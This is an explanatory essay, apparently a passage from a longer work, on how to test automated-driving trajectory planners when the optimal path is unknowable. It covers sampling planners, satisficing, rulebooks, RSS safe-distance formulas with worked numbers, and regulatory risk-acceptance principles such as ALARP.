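Sampling is a common way round this. Karaman and Frazzoli's RRT\* algorithm grows a tree of paths from the car's position. It picks a random point, joins it to the tree through the nearby connection that gives the best path, and then checks whether the new point offers its neighbours a better route. An older algorithm, RRT, joins each point to the nearest part of the tree and never revises that connection. Karaman and Frazzoli proved that RRT almost surely settles on a path that is worse than the best one. They also proved that RRT\* is asymptotically optimal, which means that, with probability 1, the best path in its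 tree gets arbitrarily close to optimal as the number of random points grows without limit.

Asymptotic optimality guarantees very little at a deadline. After 100 milliseconds the tree may hold a poor path or none at all, and the theorem gives no bound on how far the best path so far is from the optimum. Gammell and Strub (2020), in *Asymptotically Optimal Sampling-Based Motion Planning Methods*, write that in most practical problems the chance of sampling an exactly optimal path in finite time is zero. The 2011 proof covers only movement among fixed obstacles, without limits such as a car's turning circle, though later work extends it. However, the best path RRT\* has found never gets worse with more time, so a planner can stop when time runs out and use what it has.

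The car has a tenth of a second to plan, while a tester could let a computer search all night for a nearly optimal trajectory. But that trajectory would be nearly optimal only for one set of weights and one assumed future, and it would be unfair to fail the car for not finding it in so little time.

### Right at the time, wrong in hindsight

The planner cannot predict with certainty what the oncoming driver will do. Suppose the oncoming car has a 20% chance of turning into a driveway before it reaches the van. If the automated car waits, it loses 4 seconds either way. If it pulls out at once, it loses nothing when the other car turns off, but it loses 30 seconds braking and backing up when the other car keeps coming. The expected delay is 4 seconds for waiting and 0.8 × 30 = 24 seconds for pulling out, not counting any risk of a crash.

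Waiting is clearly the better decision, but in one run out of five, the replay shows that the road was empty and the car waited unnecessarily. Pulling out in those runs would have caused no delay and no incident, so a tester who looked for the best trajectory after the event would wrongly prefer it to waiting.

Planners that account for this uncertainty consider several possible futures together instead of finding the best trajectory for one. *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning with Multimodal Environmental Uncertainty* (2025) considers an intersection where another car may follow either of two paths, and limits the probability of a collision across both. This can be slow, and one of the paper's planners took 4.25 seconds to produce a trajectory.

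Contingency planners, such as the one in *RACP* (2024), split the plan into a short first part and separate continuations for what other road users might do. For example, when another car is oncoming, the planner might edge forward at a speed that still lets it either stop or pass. Once the oncoming driver has acted, that first part will usually look too cautious or too bold, because it had to suit both possibilities.

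### The highest score is partly luck

Many planners generate several candidate trajectories, score each one and follow the one with the best score. The random path planner that Koopman and Wagner describe does this, as does the planner in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten et al., 2023), which chooses among 15 candidates. The scores are estimates because they depend on forecasts and on imperfect measurements.

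Suppose that 100 candidates are equally good, and each score is the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The winner is then the candidate with the largest error in its favour, and on average it looks about 2.5 points better than it is. This exaggeration grows with the number of candidates, from about 1.5 points with 10 to about 3.2 with 1,000. Smith and Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006.

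If the candidates really are equally good, choosing the wrong one does no harm unless some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose 50 candidates wait for the oncoming car, with scoring errors of 0.1 points, and 50 squeeze past the van, with errors of 0.5 points because the training data contain few such manoeuvres. If all 100 have the same true value, the best waiting candidate looks about 0.2 points better than it is, and the best squeezing candidate about 1.1 points better. The planner will therefore nearly always squeeze past, only because its scores for that manoeuvre are less accurate.

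In practice, two trajectories that differ by a few centimetres usually share most of their scoring error, so the winner's score is exaggerated less than it would be among 100 unrelated candidates. But the exaggeration also affects any expected result that a tester produces by scoring candidates and storing the winner. A second scoring model with different errors could pick a different winner.

### Distance from the human driver

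A tester might use a human driver's trajectory from the same scene as the reference instead of looking for the best one. Researchers have done this for years in open-loop tests by measuring the average distance between planned and recorded waypoints. This measurement takes few resources and is repeatable, but there is only weak evidence that it predicts good driving.

Dauner and colleagues found in 2023 that planners with better open-loop scores tended to do worse in closed-loop tests. Even a replay of the human's drive, which matches the recording perfectly, scored only 80 out of 100 when the simulated traffic could react. The replayed car could not respond when that traffic behaved differently from the recorded traffic.

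A planner can stay close to the recording without taking the scene into account. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a small network given only the car's own speed and acceleration matched the best open-loop results on nuScenes, a standard set of driving recordings. This is possible because the human driver usually carried on as before. Guan and colleagues add that open-loop measures often penalise valid alternatives to what the driver did.

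The problem persists with newer planners. Wang and colleagues compared open-loop distance from the human trajectory with closed-loop driving scores for seven planners and found a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would mean that a smaller distance always went with a better score. UniAD had the smallest distance, 0.73 m, but the second-worst driving score. Hydra-NeXt had the best driving score, with a distance of 0.92 m. Seven planners are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. For eight planners, though, the NAVSIM score, which is based on collisions and progress instead of distance from a human trajectory, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving. The main fault may therefore be using one human trajectory as the standard, more than open-loop testing itself.

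*Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) measured how far individual plans from a driving model called VaVAM lay from the human path. The median distance was 1.2 m in simulated drives that ended in a collision and 2.0 m in drives that the model completed. A tester therefore could not have used this distance to tell the good drives from the bad. The two groups may have involved different kinds of scenes, so the result does not show that staying close to the human path causes crashes.

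They then smoothed each plan, keeping its last waypoint and the car's recent positions fixed. VaVAM's closed-loop score rose from 23.1 to 39.6, although its average distance from the human path changed by only 3 cm. UniAD's score rose from 27.8 to 37.3, although its distance grew by 3 cm. Before smoothing, 44% of VaVAM's waypoints exceeded a limit on acceleration, turning or jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes). Such faults barely affect average distance, because a jagged path can lie very close to a smooth one.

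The choice of measure matters most when a company decides whether to release an update. *ContinualDrive* (2026) retrained a planner in 12 different ways and tested whether each new version was better than the original. Two rules based on open-loop distance each approved six versions, and together they approved seven different ones. All seven scored lower than the original in closed-loop tests, though only three by a statistically detectable amount. In one case, the average distance improved by 1.5 m while the closed-loop score fell from 0.528 to 0.454. Ranking the 12 versions by open-loop distance roughly matched their closed-loop order, with a rank correlation of 0.77, but the distance could not be used to tell whether any version was better than the original.

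The main evidence on the other side is Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, in which larger models of the same design, trained with more computing power, had smaller open-loop errors and fewer closed-loop failures. The paper suggests that earlier comparisons mixed planners with different designs and training goals, which may have hidden the relationship. That criticism is fair for a comparison like Wang's, but less so for *ContinualDrive*, which compared versions of one planner. Waymo also counted a run as a failure if the car caused a collision or if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver. This biases the result, because a model that imitates people better will have fewer progress failures almost by definition.

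### What a tester can still call wrong

Many trajectories are wrong by any standard. The averaged path into the van's corner is wrong however much weight is given to delay and whatever the oncoming driver does. A trajectory that needs braking of 15 m/s² is wrong because tyres on a dry road allow only about 8 to 10 m/s². A tester can establish either fault without knowing the best trajectory, and hard limits start from faults like these.

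Some comparisons also hold under every weighting. If two plans are identical except that one waits behind the van for five extra seconds after the road has cleared, the longer wait makes that plan worse for anyone who cares about delay. It may still be acceptable, but it isn't the best plan.

Collisions with moving vehicles are harder to judge, because the test car may not be at fault. To ensure that every test case has a safe response, Li and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the vehicle on the conflicting route travels at the speed limit throughout and the vehicle in front is stationary. They then use the test car's braking and acceleration to calculate the starting positions and speeds from which it can either stop in time or cross safely. All four end-to-end autopilots they tested this way had safety problems, including collisions, traffic violations and leaving the road.

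## Defining a good-enough trajectory

A tester with no best trajectory to compare against can still set a standard and accept any trajectory that meets it. The economist Herbert Simon described this way of choosing in the 1950s when writing about people and firms, which also lack the knowledge and computing power to find the optimum.

### Satisficing

*A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) describes someone selling a house who considers $15,000 an acceptable price and anything less unacceptable. Simon called such a threshold an aspiration level. Offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The seller can take the first offer that reaches the threshold without knowing the best offer that might come. A year later Simon named this satisficing, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice".

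The chooser first decides which outcomes are satisfactory, then looks for an option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. This can greatly reduce the amount of searching. Simon tried this procedure on two chess positions in which a sequence of 16 moves allowed roughly 10^24 legal variations, and had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each.

A plan to pull out around the van is satisfactory only if it ends acceptably in all three cases, whether the oncoming driver slows down, carries on or speeds up a little. It isn't enough for the most likely case to end well.

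An earlier draft by Simon (1953) covers choices that involve several values with no common measure, such as salary and climate when choosing between two jobs. An option is satisfactory only if it reaches a separate threshold on each value, so a high salary cannot make up for an unacceptable climate.

Satisficing differs from constrained optimisation, in which a planner discards every trajectory that breaks a limit and then looks for the best-scoring one among the rest. If 1,000 trajectories stay within the limits, an optimiser looks for one of them, while a satisficing test may accept hundreds. The two can be combined by having the planner return the best-scoring trajectory it has found, which the tester only has to check against the standard.

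It also differs from accepting any plan within a fixed percentage of the optimum. That rule requires knowing the optimum, which is usually unavailable, and its results depend on the exact weights. Leaving Plan C aside, Plan A had 9 penalty points and Plan B had 8 when the penalty for an emergency stop was 1,000 points, so a 5% tolerance would reject Plan A. When that penalty was 2,000 points, the plans had 10 and 11, and the same tolerance would reject Plan B. A percentage rule can also accept a bad plan if the best one is nearly as bad.

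### The acceptance rule

For a trajectory *τ* in a given scene, let *m*₁(*τ*), *m*₂(*τ*) and so on up to *m*ₙ(*τ*) be the margins by which it keeps each of *n* hard limits. A margin is negative if the trajectory breaks the limit. Let *J*(*τ*) be the preference cost and *K* a ceiling that the cost must stay below. The trajectory is good enough if

*m*ᵢ(*τ*) ≥ 0 for every *i* from 1 to *n*, and *J*(*τ*) < *K*

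The ceiling also sets a minimum for progress. No term in the cost can be negative, so if each second of delay adds 1 point and *K* is 15, a plan that loses 15 seconds fails no matter how smooth it is.

With this ceiling, Plans A and B both pass on cost at either penalty for an emergency stop, and at any penalty up to about 3,300 points. People who disagree about which plan is better can therefore agree that both are acceptable, if they agree on the ceiling.

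If a cost penalty for small clearances replaces the hard limits, the car may still choose a plan that leaves too little room. Suppose the car should leave at least 0.8 m, and Plan C leaves 0.4 m and has a 5 in 1,000 chance of an emergency stop. At 1,000 points per stop, Plan C costs 5 points. A penalty of 5 points per metre of missing clearance raises its cost to 7, still below Plan B's 8.

A penalty of 50 points per metre raises Plan C's cost to 25, so waiting has the lower cost. But if waiting meant a delay of 30 seconds, its cost would exceed 30 points and Plan C would be preferred again. With any finite penalty, a long enough delay makes the breach worthwhile. A hard limit prevents the planner from trading a breach for saved time. There are also moral and legal grounds for such a limit, because the passengers gain the time while people outside the car share the risk.

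Simon's procedure does not guarantee that a satisfactory option exists. In the 1953 draft, he suggests that people lower their aspirations when they have trouble finding one. For a car, it makes sense to raise the ceiling on cost in the same way. If a queue of oncoming cars takes 40 seconds to go by, no plan can keep its delay below 15 seconds without squeezing past, so a fair test has to allow more time. Relaxing a hard limit would be dangerous, because the car would accept smaller gaps the longer it waited, as impatient drivers do.

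### When the rules conflict

Sometimes no trajectory keeps every rule. If a van blocks the whole lane, for example, a car that may never cross the centre line has to stay behind it. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed rulebooks for the self-driving company nuTonomy to rank rules in such cases (*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, 2019).

Each rule is a function *r* that assigns a number to an outcome, which includes the movements of all road users, not just the automated car. The number is 0 if the outcome fully keeps the rule, and it rises with the severity of the breach. For a 45 km/h speed limit, a simple rule could give 1 to any speeding, but then a car that had to speed briefly would get the same number whether or not it slowed down again. Censi and colleagues suggest measuring how long the car was over the limit, or multiplying that time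 by the largest amount by which it exceeded the limit. For a collision with a person, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to the person's body.

The ranking of the rules then produces a ranking of outcomes. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* breaks more badly than *y* does, *x* breaks some higher-ranked rule less badly. If the rules form a single list, the planner compares two outcomes on the top rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie, as in alphabetical order.

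Such a ranking could let a trivial difference on a high-ranked rule override a large difference in comfort. Thresholds help prevent this. Censi and colleagues score one type of clearance violation as max(0, *C* − *l*), where *l* is the smallest sideways gap to a stationary vehicle and *C* is the required gap. If *C* is 0.8 m, trajectories with gaps of 1.2 m and 1.5 m both score 0, so their order depends on lower-ranked rules such as path length.

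In planning experiments for nuTonomy's Renault Zoe research car, changing the order of the rules changed the planned path. The car had to get past a stationary vehicle, and its top rule was to avoid being blocked. When lane keeping ranked above clearance, the path stayed in the lane but passed too close to the vehicle. Swapping those two rules produced a path that crossed the lane boundary and left enough room. The second order suits the van scene, where there is no room to pass within the lane.

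In another, more troubling experiment, the planner received false information that two vehicles had appeared about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, and were moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s with braking limited to 3.5 m/s², so it needed 12.9 m to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane and hit the vehicle there, because that path gave it more room to brake. When collisions that were the car's fault counted as worse, it stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed.

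Censi and colleagues argue that engineers should not decide such priorities alone, and that rankings about safety and liability should be set in regulation after public debate. They consider only the top priority, human safety, to be settled. Their production cars used about 15 rules, and they estimated that covering all the driving rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200.

A rulebook always has a least bad outcome, but the acceptance rule can reject every available option. If a car can only choose between collisions, the least harmful one is the right choice, but it still breaks a hard limit. A tester should record the breach and then check whether an earlier trajectory put the car in that position.

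### Deriving a safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the model proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), limits what the automated car itself may do, given stated assumptions about everyone else. "Never be in a collision" would be a poor hard limit, because no car can guarantee it. In the paper's example, a car surrounded by others on a motorway can do nothing if one of them drives into it.

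The simplest RSS limit is the distance a car should keep from the one in front. In the worst case, the leader suddenly brakes hard, and the follower continues for a moment, perhaps even accelerating, before it brakes. The calculation uses these symbols:

- *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the speeds of the follower and the leader.
- *t* is the follower's response time.
- *a* is the most the follower may accelerate during that time.
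- *b*₁ is the least braking the follower will then apply.
- *b*₂ is the most braking to expect from the leader.

During the response time, the follower travels at most *v*₁*t* + ½*at*² and reaches a speed of *v*₁ + *at*. A car that brakes steadily at *b* from speed *v* travels *v*²/(2*b*) before it stops. The follower therefore needs another (*v*₁ + *at*)²/(2*b*₁), and the leader stops after *v*₂²/(2*b*₂). The starting gap has to cover the difference between the follower's total distance and the leader's:

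*d* = *v*₁*t* + ½*at*² + (*v*₁ + *at*)²/(2*b*₁) − *v*₂²/(2*b*₂)

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. The model assumes that the leader can brake harder than the follower, so once the two cars reach the same speed, the leader becomes the slower one and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The smallest gap is therefore at the start or the end, and a calculation based on the stopping points is enough.

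Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The follower takes 0.5 seconds to respond, may accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². The leader brakes at 8 m/s².

- Distance during the response: 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 m
- Follower's braking distance from 21 m/s: 21²/8 = 55.125 m
- Leader's braking distance: 20²/16 = 25 m
- Minimum gap: 10.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.375 m, or about 40 m

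If the follower can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s², its braking distance falls to 36.75 m and the minimum gap to 22 m. Changing this one assumption almost halves the minimum gap, from 2 seconds of driving at 20 m/s to 1.1 seconds.

A wrong assumption about braking can lead to a collision. Suppose the developers assume the car can brake at 6 m/s², but the road is wet and it manages only 4 m/s². If it starts 22 m behind the leader, in the worst case it hits the stopped leader at about 12 m/s, or 44 km/h. A tester who also assumed 6 m/s² would have passed the trajectory.

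Under the worst-case assumption that the leader can stop instantly, the last term disappears and the minimum gap in the first case is 65 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the follower would then have to treat every moving car as if it were stationary, which would prevent normal traffic. They want regulators to set reasonable values, which could differ between robots and people and between dry and icy roads.

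RSS also sets a minimum distance between cars heading towards each other, as when the automated car pulls out around the van. Both cars must be able to stop within the gap, but the one on the wrong side of the road must brake harder. Suppose the automated car is moving at 5 m/s and would brake at 4 m/s², while the oncoming car is moving at 14 m/s and would brake at 3 m/s². With the same response time and acceleration as before, the automated car needs 7.25 m and the oncoming car 44.75 m, a total of 52 m. If the oncoming car were closer than that when the automated car moved into its path, Plan C would break this limit too.

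When the gap behind a leader becomes too small, RSS requires the follower to keep within the acceleration limit during the response time and then brake at *b*₁ or more until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a follower that does this never hits the leader, provided that the leader does not reverse or brake harder than *b*₂. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the result for movement along the road with a theorem prover, software that checks each step of a proof. This is good evidence that the mathematics is correct, but the proof cannot show that the leader will brake at no more than 8 m/s².

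### Assumptions about other drivers

IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineering association IEEE (2022), defines the minimum assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour that developers must consider in their safety models for a set of driving scenarios. Testers can check safety models against this common list, so a developer can't quietly leave out the possibility that the vehicle ahead brakes. A companion document, *IEEE's Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior*, describes ways to choose values for the assumptions.

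The standard covers the leader's braking, *b*₂, in the following-distance formula because it is an assumption about another road user. It does not cover the follower's braking, *b*₁, which depends on the follower's own brakes and tyres and on the road. Changing *b*₁ reduced the minimum gap from 40 m to 22 m.

The car measures the leader's speed with its sensors, and the IEEE standard does not cover perception or prediction errors. If the car measures 20 m/s when the leader is actually travelling at 18 m/s, the minimum gap in the first case should be 45 m instead of 40 m. IEEE also states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

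### By how much a trajectory passes

If the minimum clearance is 0.8 m, a pass/fail check treats a car that leaves 0.81 m the same as one that leaves 1.5 m. The acceptance rule therefore uses margins *m*ᵢ, which come from signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time.

The simplest kind of rule compares a quantity with a threshold at one moment, and its margin is the difference. If the clearance is 1.2 m and the limit is 0.8 m, the margin is 0.4 m. Larger rules combine these comparisons:

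- "Always" takes the smallest margin over the period, because one breach is enough to break the rule.
- "Eventually" takes the largest, because one success is enough to keep it.
- "And" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger.

Suppose the rule is "always leave at least 0.8 m" and Plan A's clearance at three moments of the pass is 1.6, 1.2 and 1.4 m. Its margins are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6 m, so it satisfies the rule by the smallest of these, 0.4 m. Plan C's smallest clearance is 0.4 m, so it breaks the rule by 0.4 m. A rulebook would also assign Plan C a violation of 0.4 m, but it would assign 0 to every plan that kept the rule, regardless of margin.

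The language can also express progress. For the rule "Within 15 seconds, the car's front is eventually beyond the van's front", the margin is the furthest position the car's front reaches in that time, relative to the van's front. If the van is 5 m long and the car stays 6 m behind it, the margin is −11 m. A fairer rule would be "whenever the road has been clear for 3 seconds, the car starts to pull out within the next 5", because it would not penalize the car for waiting behind the van while a long queue of oncoming traffic passes.

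Margins help a tester find trajectories that pass by luck. In NVIDIA's camera-noise experiment, nearly a fifth of the planned trajectories shifted by the equivalent of a constant 0.6 m or more. A shift that large in the wrong direction would exceed Plan A's 0.4 m margin, so a tester might want to repeat the scene with different noise.

The margin of an "always" rule depends only on the worst moment. A car that is 0.1 m too close for a tenth of a second gets the same margin as one that is 0.1 m too close for ten seconds. When one rule's margin is in metres and another's is in seconds, which number is smaller depends on the units, so engineers can divide each margin by a typical value before combining them. The choice of typical value affects which trajectory looks closest to failing, but not whether a trajectory passes, because dividing by a positive number never changes a margin's sign.

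### The verdicts on the four plans

To apply the acceptance rule to the van example, suppose that Plan B leaves 1.2 m of clearance, as Plan A does, and that all four plans meet every hard limit except possibly the clearance limit of 0.8 m. The cost ceiling is 15 points, and an emergency stop adds 1,000 points. Plan D brakes like Plan A and has the same chance of an emergency stop.

| | Clearance margin | Preference cost | Verdict |
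|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | +0.4 m | 9 | Passes |
| Plan B | +0.4 m | 8 | Passes |
| Plan C | −0.4 m | 5 | Fails on clearance |
| Plan D | Never passes the van | 3, plus 1 per second of delay | Fails on progress after 12 seconds |

Plan C fails even though it has the lowest cost. Plans A and B both pass, although B has a lower cost, so a planner that returns Plan A in one run and Plan B in the next passes both times.

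Plans A and D both begin with the car stopping behind the van. A planner like Alpamayo's produces 6.4 seconds of motion at a time, so the first trajectory could be identical in both plans, and it would be acceptable while the oncoming car was close. The fault in Plan D appears only when the road has cleared and the planner keeps producing trajectories in which the car stays stopped. A tester therefore has to judge progress over the whole encounter, because a test that stopped after 6 seconds would pass Plan D.

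### When caution is a hazard

Plan D never hits anything, so a test that checked only for collisions would rate it highly. But caution can cause crashes as well as delays. Suppose an automated car travelling at 20 m/s mistakes a shadow for an obstacle and brakes at 8 m/s². The driver behind is 20 m back at the same speed, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². Assuming the driver doesn't accelerate before braking, the following-distance formula gives a minimum safe gap of 38 m, so the driver hits the automated car. If the automated car had braked at 3 m/s² instead, the gap would never have fallen below about 13 m.

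RSS holds the driver behind responsible for this crash because that driver was following too closely. An automated car could therefore obey every RSS limit and still be hit from behind repeatedly, so the acceptance rule needs a separate limit on hard braking without good reason, or a large penalty for it.

A stationary car can also hold up an ambulance. Under Plan D, an ambulance approaching from behind needs a gap in the oncoming traffic long enough to pass two vehicles instead of one. A ceiling of 15 points, chosen for ordinary traffic, would be far too high here. Under draft UN guidance from spring 2026, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, an ADS should have strategies for detecting and responding to instructions from road-safety agents. These include instructions to give way or move out of the way, and may come as lights or sirens. The manufacturer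 may also meet the requirement by remote intervention or by letting the agent drive the car.

The limits themselves can make a car needlessly cautious. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a rule under which a car changes lanes only if nobody else has to adjust their speed. In dense traffic, a car following this rule might never find a large enough gap, and it would block the road while it waited. The researchers warn that overly defensive driving also confuses human drivers.

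The UN regulation on automated driving, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) records as adopted in June 2026, addresses the problem in a provision on unreasonable disruption to traffic. Almost any manoeuvre affects somebody, so the draft guidance had to explain how much disruption is reasonable. According to *GlobalAutoRegs' ADS guidance and interpretation (2026)*, the UK proposed wording in April 2026 to make clear that the provision allows normal interaction, even where other road users have to adapt their speed. The UK's examples are joining from a slip road, slowing for traffic lights and waiting to turn across oncoming traffic. *GlobalAutoRegs' Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation (2026)* lists further refinement of the draft before a UN meeting in September.

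The word "unreasonable" leaves room for judgement, which the collision requirement does not. Under the draft global technical regulation, a parallel UN text, the driving behaviour of an ADS "shall not cause collisions". The industry group Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) objected that this absolute wording does not account for blocked sensors, unpredictable road users or the physics of stopping, and asked for a standard based on unreasonable risk instead. The objection is strong if the requirement covers every collision the system plays a part in, but weaker for a limit like the RSS following distance, which a car can keep without controlling what others do.

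By analogy with the UK's examples, Plan A's wait for the oncoming car is normal interaction, even if a driver behind also has to stop. Plan D's wait is normal at first too, but it becomes hard to defend once the road has cleared. The examples include no time limit in seconds, so developers still have to choose one and justify it.

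## The case for accepting less than the best

Plans A and B both pass the acceptance rule. The rule does not explain why a company may put a car on public roads that uses plans which might not be the best, when people outside the car share the risk. A justification has to cover the whole ADS as well as each trajectory, and it runs roughly like this:

1. All driving carries some risk.
2. Nobody can reliably identify the best trajectory.
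3. Every trajectory that the test accepts keeps the hard limits.
4. The residual risk of the whole ADS, which is the risk that remains after the safety measures are in place, is below a threshold that somebody has justified.
5. Refusing the ADS would cost lives or leave people without transport.

If all five hold, it is reasonable to use an ADS whose trajectories are good enough. The last two are the hardest to defend.

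### Why the best is too much to ask

ISO Guide 51, an international guide to writing safety standards, accepts that products and systems carry some inherent risk. *Risk Management Core* (2023) applies this to automated driving and adds that some risk remains even when the system behaves exactly as its designers specified, because it drives in open traffic. A car can always stay parked, so this only shows that anyone who wants the journey has to accept some risk, not how much or who should bear it.

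A planner cannot find the best trajectory because people weigh delay and risk differently, computing time is short and other drivers' behavior is uncertain. These limits justify accepting a lesser trajectory when the planner had no practical way to find a better one. But the planner may still be able to identify which of the trajectories it has found is safer, and these limits are no reason to ignore that one.

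Hard limits stop the planner from risking other people's safety to save a few seconds, but the limits depend on assumptions. The 22 m following distance was safe only if the car could brake at 6 m/s². Developers can respond by deriving the limits from the failure rate they are prepared to accept. *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* takes this approach, using the car's capabilities, outside conditions and statistical knowledge to set limits on driving decisions.

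Suppose the cars ahead of a company's fleet brake suddenly a million times a year, and the company will accept at most one collision a year from its own cars braking too weakly. It can then assume that its cars will brake at 6 m/s² or more only if they fall short at most once in a million cases. If they fall short once in 10,000 cases, there could be 100 collisions a year, and the company has to assume weaker braking and leave a larger gap.

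### Six thresholds and one fleet

Whoever approves an ADS has to accept its residual risk. Some regulatory systems have a clear criterion for doing so, and others need a more ad hoc justification, according to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *4.2 Risk acceptance*. Six risk-acceptance principles come up repeatedly, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same fleet.

Imagine a city of one million people in which an automated fleet would drive a billion miles a year. Assume that everyone knows the true death rates, which in practice they would have to estimate:

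- Human drivers on the same roads kill 10 people per billion miles. One of the 10 is a pedestrian who steps out from behind a stopped bus.
- Competent and careful human drivers would kill 6.
- A rival automated fleet, already in service in a similar city, kills 4.
- The new ADS would kill 5, including 3 pedestrians at stopped buses, because it passes buses at 40 km/h.

**Positive risk balance** compares the ADS with human drivers. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving made it a condition for licensing in 2017, according to Koopman and Widen's *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024). The new ADS passes, with 5 deaths against 10, but the result depends on which human drivers it is compared with. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the safest, so a comparison that ignores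 road type could reverse the verdict. Koopman and Widen also cite a 2018 study by Liu and colleagues, which suggests that people might tolerate automated cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement. The new ADS is only twice as safe, which is below both thresholds.

**GAMAB**, from the French for "globally at least as good", is a railway principle that compares a new system with an equivalent one already in service. The new ADS fails by 5 to 4 if the rival fleet counts as equivalent, but passes if only human-driven cars do. "Globally" means that a system may be worse on one hazard if it makes up for it on others, so the deaths at bus stops count only towards the total.

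**Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM)** starts from the lowest death rate of any age group, that of children between about 5 and 15. The European railway standard EN 50126 gave this rate as 2 in 10,000 a year and allowed a new technical system to add about a twentieth of it, or 1 in 100,000, to any individual's risk. Five deaths a year, spread evenly over the city's residents, is a risk of 1 in 200,000 each, so the ADS passes. At three billion miles a year it would kill 15 people and fail, even if it replaced human drivers who would have killed 30, because MEM caps the risk from the new system without subtracting the risk it removes.

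**As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP)** is a standard from British case law that requires whoever creates a risk to reduce it unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For example, slowing to 20 km/h beside stopped buses might prevent two of the three deaths there and add 4.5 seconds over 50 m. If the fleet passes 100 million stopped buses a year, the total delay is 125,000 hours, which costs $2.5 million at $20 an hour, or $1.25 million for each death prevented. A regulator that values preventing a death at $10 million would fail the ADS until it slows down.

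**Absence of unreasonable risk** is the prevailing criterion in the US and the EU, while Britain mainly uses ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable), according to Koopman and Widen. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, by Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues, describes how Waymo applies the criterion by assessing residual risk to decide whether a system is ready for release. The criterion sets no numerical threshold. An industry white paper defines unreasonable risk by society's moral ideas, and *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) objects that the white paper's companion definition of acceptable risk seems to give developers disproportionate influence. In practice, regulators look for a specific defect that a recall could fix, and they would probably treat three similar deaths at bus stops as such a defect.

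Regulators who look for individual faults can miss driving that is poor on average. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines a city in which every car drives as well as a typical 18-year-old. The roads could be much more dangerous than today's, even with no single fault for a regulator to find.

**The competent and careful human driver** is a stricter comparison than the average driver, whose record includes drunk and distracted driving. The ADS passes on death rate, by 5 to 6, but fails on behaviour because a careful driver slows down beside a stopped bus and the ADS does not.

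| Principle | Compares the ADS with | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | Human drivers, 10 deaths | Passes |
| GAMAB | Rival fleet, 4 deaths | Fails |
| MEM | 10 deaths a year per million residents | Passes |
| ALARP | Cost of preventing more deaths | Fails |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | What society will tolerate | Probably fails |
| Competent and careful driver | Careful drivers, 6 deaths | Passes on rate, fails on behaviour |

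Slowing down beside buses would cut the deaths to 3 a year, including one at a bus stop, as with human drivers. The ADS would then satisfy all six principles, if nobody knew of another easy improvement. A company that chose its principle after seeing the figures could have picked one that made the change unnecessary, so it should choose beforehand and explain why.

### The safer plan that was already there

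The most awkward objection to good-enough trajectories comes from ALARP, the principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. A company could use "good enough" as an excuse not to ask whether the car had a safer plan than the one that passed. That excuse is inadequate if the safer plan was known and easy to adopt.

Suppose a planner has found both Plan A and Plan B. Compared with Plan B, Plan A adds delay and harder braking equivalent to 3 seconds of delay, but it reduces the chance of an emergency stop from 3 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. Over 1,000 vans, choosing Plan A therefore adds the equivalent of 3,000 seconds, or 50 minutes, and avoids two emergency stops on average. That is 25 minutes per avoided stop, or $8.33 at $20 an hour.

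Whether that is too much depends on how often an emergency stop kills somebody. We ignore injuries, keep the value of $10 million per death prevented, and assume that the regulator considers a cost grossly disproportionate when it exceeds three times the benefit.

| Emergency stops per death | Benefit of avoiding one stop | Cost ÷ benefit | Under ALARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $10.00 | 0.8 | Must choose Plan A |
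| 3 million | $3.33 | 2.5 | Must choose Plan A |
| 10 million | $1.00 | 8.3 | May choose Plan B |

In the middle row, an ordinary comparison of costs would favour Plan B. ALARP still requires Plan A, because it deliberately favours safety.

After discarding the plans that break a hard limit, the planner therefore has to compare the remaining ones on risk, rather than return the first that passes or the one with the lowest preference cost. It may choose a riskier plan only if the safer one's drawbacks are far too great. There is always a slower plan, such as creeping past the van at walking pace, but the planner doesn't have to choose it once the extra delay is grossly disproportionate to the tiny reduction in risk.

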